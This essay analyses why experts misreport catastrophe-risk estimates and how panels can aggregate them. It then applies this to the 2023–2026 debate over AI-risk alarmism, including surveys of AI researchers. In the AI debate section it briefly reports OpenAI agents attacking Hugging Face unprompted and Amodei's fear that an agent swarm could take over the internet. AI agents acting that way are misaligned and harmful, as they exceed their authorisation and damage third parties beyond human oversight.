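All of these payments depend on an outcome that someone can observe in time, which catastrophes often don't provide. Even when the outcome comes soon enough, the expert may be unable to collect or use the money. Lehmann gives the example of an employee who estimates the chance that their firm will go bankrupt next quarter, but won't be paid if it does. This employee does best to report zero, whatever they believe. The same goes for an expert who doubts that money will be of any use after a global pandemic. A scoring rule can therefore lead experts to understate a risk when they had no reason to misreport it before.

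The decision can also prevent the outcome being forecast. Suppose an official starts a vaccination programme, which removes the risk entirely, whenever a single expert reports a risk of 15% or more. If an expert believes the risk is 40% and reports it, the programme prevents the catastrophe and the quadratic score pays $840. Reporting 15% also triggers the programme but pays about $978. Reporting less than 15% leaves the risk in place and pays less than $700 on average. The expert therefore does best to report 15%, and the official doesn't learn that the expert thought the risk was much higher.

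The official could instead ask how likely the catastrophe would be *without* the programme, but once the programme starts, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Boutilier's model avoids this problem because the mayor's choice of venue doesn't affect the weather. The model would suit forecasts of a volcanic eruption, which officials can't prevent, better than forecasts of a preventable epidemic.

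Asking for separate forecasts with and without a policy can also mislead. Karger and colleagues point out that governments are most likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one. To prevent this, they ask forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and that everything else stays the same. This makes the question clearer, but it doesn't make the answer any easier to check.

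### Paying experts to predict each other

Karger and colleagues designed *reciprocal scoring* for questions like these. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams and pay each forecaster according to how close their estimate is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to look for the truth, their best way to predict its median is to look for the truth themselves.

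They tested this idea on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. Another competed to match a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third, unscored group had no incentive to be accurate. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, measured from the unscored group's average. Lower numbers are better.

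| Group | Central estimates | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who had to match the superforecasters did about as well as people scored on outcomes when giving a single best estimate, and slightly worse when describing the whole range of possibilities. But Lehmann objects that the experiment didn't test two groups predicting each other. Participants had to match recognised experts who were themselves scored against the real outcomes, so aiming for the truth was an obvious strategy. When nobody can answer the question, neither team is predicting people who are scored that way.

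A second study used two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the scheme rewards agreement, though Karger and colleagues find it encouraging. The forecasters' estimates of total deaths, which can be checked, were too low. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by late September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

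Karger and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that forecasters will report their private information. Each forecaster in their model cares about the truth with strength α and about matching the others with strength π, and does best to report exactly what their own evidence suggests. However, the model assumes that forecasters have no public information in common. Suppose instead that they all know a public estimate, and that an honest forecaster would give private evidence a weight of h. If the others give their private evidence a weight of w, the forecaster expects their average to lie only wh of the way from the public estimate to the forecaster's own evidence. In equilibrium,

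(α + π)w = αh + πwh, so w = αh / (α + π(1 − h)).

If private and public evidence are equally good, h is 1/2. A forecaster who cares equally about truth and the prize then gives private evidence a weight of 1/3, and one who cares only about the prize gives it no weight. A larger prize may encourage more effort, but it also makes forecasters rely more on public evidence.

Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may hold back private information, such as an article in a language few people read. They recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, but it rises to 61% if each has a 1% chance. A volcanologist who alone has seen last night's gas readings would have to ignore them to win the prize.

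Reciprocal scoring can motivate effort where no outcome is available, but it doesn't remove any of the three motives for misreporting. It replaces the wish to stand out with a reason to conform, so forecasters who expect the other team to exaggerate have a reason to exaggerate too. Lehmann points out that such methods assume experts don't care what the official does with their answers. Experts who do care will weigh the prize against the chance to influence the decision, as the weather forecaster did.

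Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them for policy or business. In one experiment he describes, online workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth, while workers on flat pay were more honest. Telling people that honesty will maximise their earnings, without explaining how, seems to work better. In a 2013 study by Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. But the assurance isn't always true, and experts on a risk panel are more likely than most people to check whether it is.

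### Weighting experts by their test results

An official who can't check the main estimate can still check experts on other questions. In Roger Cooke's *classical model*, experts answer questions about the unknown risk along with test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know. For each question, they might give a low figure that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle figure, and a high figure that they think has a 5% chance of being too low. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss the truth about twice, once on each side. Cooke's method multiplies a calibration score by a score for how narrow the ranges are, and uses the result as the expert's weight.

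According to *Expert Elicitation*, fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate, and weighting experts by performance produced more accurate and more informative combinations than weighting them equally. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data on 530 experts and 580 test questions and likewise found that the medians of performance-weighted combinations outperformed those of equally weighted ones. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that very large errors are so common among experts that a simple average may not stabilize as the panel grows.

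Weighting experts by their performance on test questions works well against honest overconfidence. It does much less to prevent strategic exaggeration, because an expert can answer the test questions honestly and then exaggerate the one estimate that nobody can check. On the panel of five (1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%), the 40% expert couldn't raise an equally weighted mean above 23.6% if the others were honest. But if this expert does well on the test and receives 40% of the weight, with 15% for each of the others, a report of about 93% brings the panel figure to 40%.

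Test questions do help reduce the reputational incentive to exaggerate, since experts can show their skill on them instead of attracting attention with a bold estimate of the catastrophe. But the organisers have to find enough suitable questions. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding, and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Skill at predicting next month's small earthquakes also doesn't guarantee skill at estimating the chance of an unprecedented eruption. An expert who understands the volcano but is bad at giving ranges may get almost no weight, and the panel then loses what that expert knows.

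### Rules that withstand a saboteur

Other methods accept that some reports will be false and try to limit the damage. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study a panel of n experts who each see evidence pointing to "yes" or "no" and report which. The honest experts are equally accurate, though their errors may be related. Up to k others are saboteurs who know the true answer, see everyone's reports and can coordinate. The official wants a rule that minimizes the worst-case gap between its performance and that of someone who knows exactly how to interpret the honest reports.

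If the official measures error by the distance between the panel's probability and the truth, the best rule is a trimmed mean that drops the k lowest and k highest reports. Suppose two of ten experts may be saboteurs, and six of the ten say yes. Dropping two reports from each side leaves four yeses out of six, or 67%. If the official measures error by the square of that distance, the best rule also pulls the result towards the middle, and the official has to know how common the event is and how accurate honest experts are.

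These results hold only if saboteurs are a small enough share of the panel. When both answers are equally likely beforehand and honest experts are right 80% of the time, the limit for the trimmed mean is 37.5%. If honest experts are right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to about 17%, so even one saboteur on a panel of five is too many. Above the limit, the official does best to ignore the panel.

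For rare catastrophes, a more troubling assumption in Guo and Kong's main result is that a single honest "yes" makes the event more likely than not. Suppose the chance of an eruption in a given month is 1%, and an instrument gives a warning before 80% of eruptions and in 20% of quiet months. A warning then raises the chance only to about 4%, so the result doesn't apply.

They also show that one saboteur can be enough to defeat any rule when experts report probabilities and may differ greatly in what they know. Suppose one expert knows that the volcano will erupt and says 100%, a saboteur says 0%, and everyone else knows nothing and says 50%. The official would see the same reports if the volcano were safe and the two had swapped roles, so no rule can do better than 50%.

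*Strategic Expert Aggregation*, published in *Decision Analysis* in 2026, tests how one anomalous expert affects standard methods of combining expert estimates. In the dispute it studies, each side names a figure and an arbitrator must choose one of them. Before naming its figure, a side asks experts what settlement the arbitrator is likely to prefer. In simulations, a single anomalous expert sharply increased the losses from bad offers under linear pooling, logarithmic pooling and a simplified version of Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on test questions. Cooke's method failed even though, as the study's online supplement explains, the simulated experts had the same biases on the test questions as on the real one. A strategic expert could hide the bias during the test, which would make the weights even less useful.

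The study's alternative is a statistical model that estimates each expert's bias and reliability from how much they disagree with the others. It cut both the average and the worst losses by a factor of four to six when one expert was anomalous. In an example about a player's salary, removing the analyst who disagreed most changed the team's recommended offer of $7.57 million by only $0.29 million, because the model had already discounted that analyst.

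Both approaches can be used without knowing why an expert is lying, so they offer some protection against all three motives, as long as few experts lie. But Guo and Kong assume that everyone except the saboteurs is honest, whereas nearly all strategic experts report extremes under a trimmed mean. A model that learns from disagreement will also be wrong if most experts share a bias. And both approaches discount an honest expert who is the only one who saw the alarming gas readings.

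### Changing how the panel works

Officials can also ask experts for their beliefs and recommendations separately. The expert who believes the risk is 5% but wants the decision maker to act on 15% could then report 5% and recommend spending $150 million. This gives experts an honest way to ask for more caution, but if the official sets the budget from the probabilities alone, the expert still has a reason to write 15%. One solution is to use the median of the recommended budgets and publish the probabilities alongside it. The form should ask for numbers, since *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* warns that words such as "likely" are inadequate on their own. Some knowledge may fit neither question, such as an engineer's doubt that flood barriers would be ready in time.

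Requiring reasons and evidence makes all three kinds of misreporting harder. Colleagues can check a gas reading or a calculation, but not a probability of 40%. Shared evidence can also resolve some sincere disagreements, and it embarrasses people who make bold, unsupported claims. Karger and colleagues suggest encouraging effort by having outside judges rate forecasters' explanations for logic, accuracy and creativity. But experienced people can't always explain a sound hunch, and some evidence is confidential. A strict demand for evidence can also bias a panel towards low estimates, as it did with the IPCC's 2007 range for sea level.

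Disclosing interests helps an official judge how far to discount experts who may want a different decision. Boutilier's deduction and most models of cheap talk depend on this information. But disclosure forms usually cover money and jobs, and an expert's strongest motive may be a conviction about how much risk society should accept. Disclosure can also lead the audience to discount an honest expert's warning just because the expert has a visible interest. Some experts may respond by exaggerating more, as they do in the model where only some listeners are credulous.

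Anonymity mainly affects reputation. It protects scientists who fear accusations of alarmism and removes the publicity that rewards extreme claims. But it also removes the risk of embarrassment that restrains experts who want to influence the decision. The ski judges, whose bias was small, scored under their own names. Readers of anonymous reports also can't tell which estimate came from the leading specialist on the question. If only the organisers know who gave each estimate, they can still ask for evidence and track each expert's accuracy, but experts have to trust them not to leak the names.

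Publishing every estimate, instead of just the panel figure, helps most when experts sincerely disagree. An expert who thinks the others are wrong can put their own number on the record without distorting it to move an average. The official still needs a rule for setting the budget, and experts still face whatever incentives that rule creates. Newspapers may also report only the highest number, which rewards an expert who wants attention. An expert who dislikes controversy may move their estimate towards the middle to avoid standing out. Publishing only the lowest and highest estimates would be worse, because a single expert could then control either end of the range.

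## Accusations of alarmism and minimisation in the AI risk debate

Most of these remedies need an organiser who picks the rule, pays the experts and asks for their evidence, and the public debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence has none. Company heads, researchers, investors and politicians all give estimates, and each camp accuses the other of making claims that serve its own interests. Some accusers allege misreporting, while others claim only that a person stands to gain or has made a mistake.

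### From 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reports the replies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this didn't fit the idea of a corporate conspiracy. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, called the extinction claims a "quasi-religious ideology" that big companies used to promote their products. She and others also thought the claims distracted from copyright theft and lost jobs.

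Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, sided with Ng but made a milder charge. He accused Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, of "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to ban open research. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, he added that "lying" was not his word, that some technology leaders were genuinely worried, and that they exaggerated the risk. LeCun meant that they overestimated the risk, and people who report a mistaken belief aren't exaggerating in the strategic sense.

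The 2025 dispute began when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote that many people were "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity", according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests instead of the public's. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

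Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he also had an interest in the outcome. These interests don't show that either man misstated his beliefs.

### Autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and he denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt".

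Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but didn't call it fake. Coxon said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

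Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He mentions that earlier warnings had drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

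President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the wave of alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks had also described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

Trump's accusation and Sacks's claim that Anthropic seeks regulation for profit are hard to reconcile. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). If the regulation would ruin Anthropic, then Anthropic isn't seeking it for profit. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to call for the regulation if it hurt rivals more, and that would answer Trump's question.

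Other critics made more modest claims. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. For example, the government would require other companies to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considers those giving the warnings sincere but unreliable, and objects that they amplify all evidence that seems to confirm their fears. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, doesn't allege a plot but also worries that the warnings will distract people who blindly believe them from economic and social dangers.

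### Motives and rewards

The table pairs each accusation with the motive it implies and with a rule or audience that would make the misreporting worthwhile.

| Accusation | Motive | What would reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies overstate the danger to get rules that burden rivals | A different decision | An official who acts on the most alarming report |
| Companies overstate the danger to make their products look powerful | Money from investors and customers | Buyers who take danger as a sign of ability |
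| Companies stress extinction to divert attention from present harms | A different decision | Officials with time for only one problem |
| Campaigners overstate the danger to win donations or fame | Attention | Donors and editors who choose the boldest claim |
| Companies and investors understate the danger to avoid regulation | A different decision | A rule that permits regulation only if everyone sees a danger |
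| Opponents of a slowdown overstate the danger from China | A different decision | Maximin, if losing to China is on the list of outcomes |

A company seeking regulatory capture wants rules strict enough to burden its rivals but not so strict that it has to close. If officials acted on the highest estimate, the company would do best to report only the level of risk that would justify those rules, because a more alarming report might bring a ban. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which is more than any AI company looking for an advantage would want. But if officials average the company's warnings with the president's dismissals, the company has to overstate the risk to get even moderate rules. So a very alarming warning could come from a company with moderate aims, or from someone who is very alarmed.

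The distraction charge is easier to test. A company that wanted people to forget about jobs would avoid the subject, but Amodei's essay lists serious economic disruption among the main risks, and Sharp complains that Amodei had warned of 20% unemployment the year before. This is good evidence against the charge in Amodei's case, but not in the case of other companies. Extinction warnings could also crowd out other news even if nobody intends them to.

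### Alexander's three arguments

Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026) calls the accusations of hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false" and gives three arguments against them.

Alexander first argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. He also lists Hinton, Bengio and several people who left AI companies. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

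This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the concern. Giving up money also separates these warnings from cheap talk, in which the speaker sacrifices nothing. But a sacrifice is better evidence that someone cares about the decision than that their estimate is accurate. Someone who gives up a fortune to slow AI down may want far more caution than officials would choose based on the same estimate, which gives that person a motive to overstate the risk. A list of worried people also doesn't show that outsiders worry as much as insiders. Showing this would require asking both groups the same question.

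Philip Ball makes the best objection to this argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate for years, so outsiders may have picked up the fear from insiders. But Ball also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It came out before OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, so those companies may have spread the fear but can't have started it.

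The second argument is that company leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. In 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he hoped competing developers could learn to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

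A plan to sell shares in 2026 can't explain statements made in 2013, so the early record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his concern about AI to make money. It is weaker evidence about his current estimates, because a person can sincerely fear something for years and still exaggerate the risk once there is something to gain. Testing this would require comparable probabilities from before and after he founded Anthropic, and the early statements Alexander quotes don't include any.

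Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He came to favour slowing down in 2026, by which time Anthropic was ahead. Critics can point to that timing, but progress sped up and the Hugging Face attack happened in the same period, so the timing doesn't show whether he was responding to Anthropic's lead or to these events.

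Sharp and Alexander both cite Amodei's warnings at OpenAI. Sharp recalls that in 2019 Amodei and others there thought GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's, was too dangerous to release, and sees this as poor judgment. Alexander describes Amodei as so anxious that he constantly insisted OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release, which suggests he was sincere. Both can be right, and the warnings of a sincere forecaster who raises too many alarms still need discounting, though for poor judgment rather than dishonesty.

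Alexander's third argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Trump, from the opposite camp, makes the same point when he asks about bankruptcy. Telling customers that a product might kill them, and that its maker has no plan to prevent this, is an odd way to advertise. The Pentagon also tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and officials temporarily banned one of its more advanced models.

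This is the weakest of the three arguments, since companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and this one may not be foolish. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. If all competitors have to slow down together, the leader keeps its lead and spends less on competing. Investors might also take the warning as a claim about what the technology can do, especially as Amodei predicts in the same essay that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

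Together, the arguments refute the claim that companies made up the danger, but they do not weaken Karpf's criticism, because he accepts that Amodei is sincere.

### The charge of minimisation

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling safety advocates a "doomer cult" or linking them to the political left. All nine spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts belonged to people with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund campaigns against regulation. Johnston concludes that the charge of running an influence campaign applies equally to the accusers and their targets.

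Johnston's evidence shows that people with an interest in avoiding regulation promoted the backlash, but not that they privately believe AI is more dangerous than they say. One would also expect a sudden spike from sincere critics who had just seen a post they disagreed with reach 100 million people. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so his sample can't show how much of the criticism came from insiders. He acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, and that groups warning about AI are also well funded.

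Money could influence researchers on either side. Someone whose laboratory depends on grants from AI companies has a reason to play down dangers that might lead to regulation, while someone paid by a charity set up to prevent extinction has a reason to play them up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the risks overblown, and his interest is as plain as Amodei's because his company sells the chips that AI developers need.

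In September Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), writing in the subtitle that the dangers are real but that doomerism may be counterproductive. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), calling Pinker's public writing about AI "dishonorable". According to Alexander, Pinker denied making personal attacks and said he had mainly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous.

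Experts accused of minimising AI risk can defend themselves better by giving reasons than by denying the accusation, because other people can check the reasons. Sharp argues, for example, that launching nuclear weapons usually takes more than one human, and that most large financial institutions keep backup records disconnected from any network. These points might be wrong or incomplete, but their accuracy would be the same even if the chip industry had paid for them.

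### The other worst cases

People who oppose slowing AI development also warn of disasters. Trump says that restraint would let China overtake the United States, and that China alone is happy about the campaign against AI. He also wrote that Xi Jinping, China's president, had recently promised not to obstruct AI, but Stan (2026) notes in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that he gave no source. In 2023 LeCun warned that a small number of companies would control AI if regulation went their way, and Ng said his greatest fear was that overhyped risks would lead to rules that crush innovation. These warnings deserve the same questions about probability and evidence as claims about extinction.

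Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses worst cases on both sides. He writes that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. To someone who finds both outcomes intolerable, having a fairly careful company at the front of the race looks like the natural compromise, and it is also the outcome that suits Anthropic best.

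Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to this reasoning in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He criticises a plan that Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin finds its tone much wiser than that of people who openly want American dominance, but says the two plans are effectively the same. Both rest on the claim that "we are the good guys" and must get there first. His objection holds even if all the competitors state their fears honestly, because they will all speed up if they fear each other enough.

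### Does anyone act on the highest estimate?

Overstating the danger of AI would be a powerful tactic if governments followed the most alarming credible estimate. In September 2026 President Trump was doing nearly the opposite. On the 19th he promised to look out for "BAD" uses of AI but said the existing courts could deal with them. Vice President Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act. In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) notes that Lina Khan, a prominent critic of big technology companies, also stressed enforcing existing law, although she was open to new rules as well.

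Sanders's proposed ban comes closest to a worst-case rule, but it was one senator's plan. Even Amodei doesn't act on the worst case alone. He says pacing doesn't mean halting the training of new models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's follow-up proposes principles for legislation that include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. An official who acted only on the highest estimates would probably go much further.

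New federal laws in the United States normally need the agreement of both houses of Congress and the president. This resembles the rule that allows protection only when every panel member sees a high risk. Opponents of regulation therefore need to keep only one powerful person unconvinced, while supporters gain little by raising an estimate that is already high. The comparison is rough, since politicians also respond to voters, and alarming reports can change voters' minds. But it suggests that understatement may have been at least as useful as overstatement in Washington that autumn.

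### How the news selects voices

Journalists decide which estimates the public hears, though they have no formal rule for combining them. Ball finds it strange that a junior researcher set off such a large debate by repeating claims that others had made for years. He complains that reporters rarely asked about the basis for the claims and assumed that people who build the technology must know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied only "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton told the programme that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

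However, the coverage didn't simply favour the highest number. Coxon's most quoted posts said that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade and gave no probability. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is far below Kokotajlo's figure of about 80%. Editors also value insiders, and Coxon had just resigned, while Hubinger was a senior employee who publicly agreed with him. paddo (2026) estimates in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's thread got 28 times as many views as an earlier safety-related resignation from OpenAI. The July attack had already made people nervous, so the timing may explain this as much as what Coxon wrote does.

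Sceptics also found plenty of outlets. Besides the president's posts and Sacks's podcast, magazines and websites published essays by Pinker, Ball, Lind, Sharp and Albergotti within about a month. The danger may therefore be that news outlets select people at *both* extremes and leave out those in the middle. Suppose a broadcaster invites the most and least worried members of the panel of five, who believe 40% and 1%. Viewers who average the two estimates get 20.5%, about four times the panel's median of 5%. If both guests exaggerate as much as they can, they say 100% and zero, and viewers get 50%.

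Experts who want to be on television have another incentive to exaggerate. In the example, an expert who puts the risk at 10% won't be invited unless they claim more than 40% or less than 1%, so they have a reason to exaggerate in either direction, whatever they want officials to do. None of these critics measured how often broadcasters choose guests this way, so the example shows an incentive but doesn't establish that it affects AI coverage.

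### An interest is not a misreport

Nearly everyone prominent in this debate has something to gain from being believed. Suppose ten company heads would all profit from alarm about AI, and the four who are sincerely alarmed issue warnings. If one of the other six also issues a warning for profit, four of the five warnings are sincere, but if all six do, only four of the ten are. All ten have the same interest in both cases, so readers can't use that interest to work out what share of the warnings is sincere.

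People with similar interests also say different things. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, while the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. Dismissals of the risk can also go back years. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". If Amodei's early statements are evidence of his sincerity, Zuckerberg's answer should be some evidence of his, though Zuckerberg already ran a company that was investing in AI.

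People's interests can also shape what they believe. Ball thinks technology leaders have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. If he is right, they have a motivational bias rather than an intent to deceive, and the remedy would be to have people who don't share their interest examine the evidence.

Karpf's criticism applies whether or not Amodei is sincere. He doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because they would either earn far less than the employees beside them and start applying for jobs there, or depend on the company's own funders for comparable pay. He adds that supervisors inside banks have power only because the government requires banks to admit them. A government could respond by choosing and paying the evaluators itself, without first deciding whether Amodei's warnings are honest.

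## Whether stated AI risk estimates look strategic

An official who wants to use estimates of AI risk, for example to set a budget, needs to know whether people misreport them. Strategic reporting should leave certain signs in the answers, but honest reporting could produce all of the same signs.

| Sign of strategic reporting | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Estimates differ between public and anonymous settings | The most worried people are the likeliest to speak out, and short public quotes leave out doubts |
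| Estimates change when accuracy pays | People think harder when money is at stake |
| Estimates follow financial or career interests | People who already worry about AI choose to work on its dangers |
| Estimates bunch at the ends of the scale | People round small probabilities to zero, or are sincerely almost certain |
| Estimates shift with the announced decision rule | People treat the rule as a clue to what the question means, or allow for colleagues' errors |

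### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its most recent results, from a survey carried out in 2024 and published in 2026. Alexander cites this survey in his first argument. He reports a median estimate of 10% or more for the outcome the survey asked about, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He adds that 72% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority.

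Concern seems to have grown since the 2023 survey, in which most versions of the question had a median of 5%. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10% that year, depending on the wording. If Alexander's figure comes from the wording that drew the highest answers, concern may hardly have risen.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method using the 2023 survey as an example. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers and offered $50 for taking part. About 15% (2,778 people) responded. Each was randomly given one of three versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for the version about "future AI advances" in general and for the version that added a limit of 100 years. It was 10% for the version about humans' inability to control advanced AI.

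The version that mentioned losing control should have received the lower estimate, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. The organisers assigned the versions at random, so neither group had more reason to mislead. Mentioning control probably made people think of a particular scenario. A change of wording alone can therefore double the median, so anyone who finds a similar gap between two groups of experts needs to check first that both answered the same question.

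The answer format may matter even more. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which some people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant such tiny numbers when they wrote 5%, since they would naturally have rounded them to 0% or 1%. It also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest.

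A commenter on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. This is possible, since 85% of those invited did not take part. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The best evidence against the objection is that respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median risk estimate of 5%. This counts against strategic reporting too, because people who have thought little about a subject are unlikely to be campaigning on it.

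AI Impacts concedes that it doesn't know which outcomes respondents had in mind. Some wrote about disasters other than extinction, and literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5% estimate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines as all variations on a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. News coverage can thus turn honest answers into an exaggerated claim.

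### Employers, careers and selection

Depending on its interests, a company can reward its staff for overstating the danger or for understating it. In 2023 AI Impacts found a median estimate of at least 5% among researchers in both industry and academia. Alexander's argument about outsiders needed this comparison, which partly supports it. But the two incentives could cancel out within industry, and the medians could differ even though both were at least 5%.

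*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 experts about the possibility that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development. Those at the leading companies regularly discussed this with colleagues, and their superiors encouraged them to. The academics were systematically sceptical. The paper suggests that the divide may be due to the company researchers' closeness to the most capable systems or to a difference in culture. Financial incentives could also explain it, since a company benefits if investors expect its systems to improve themselves, but 25 interviews can't separate these causes.

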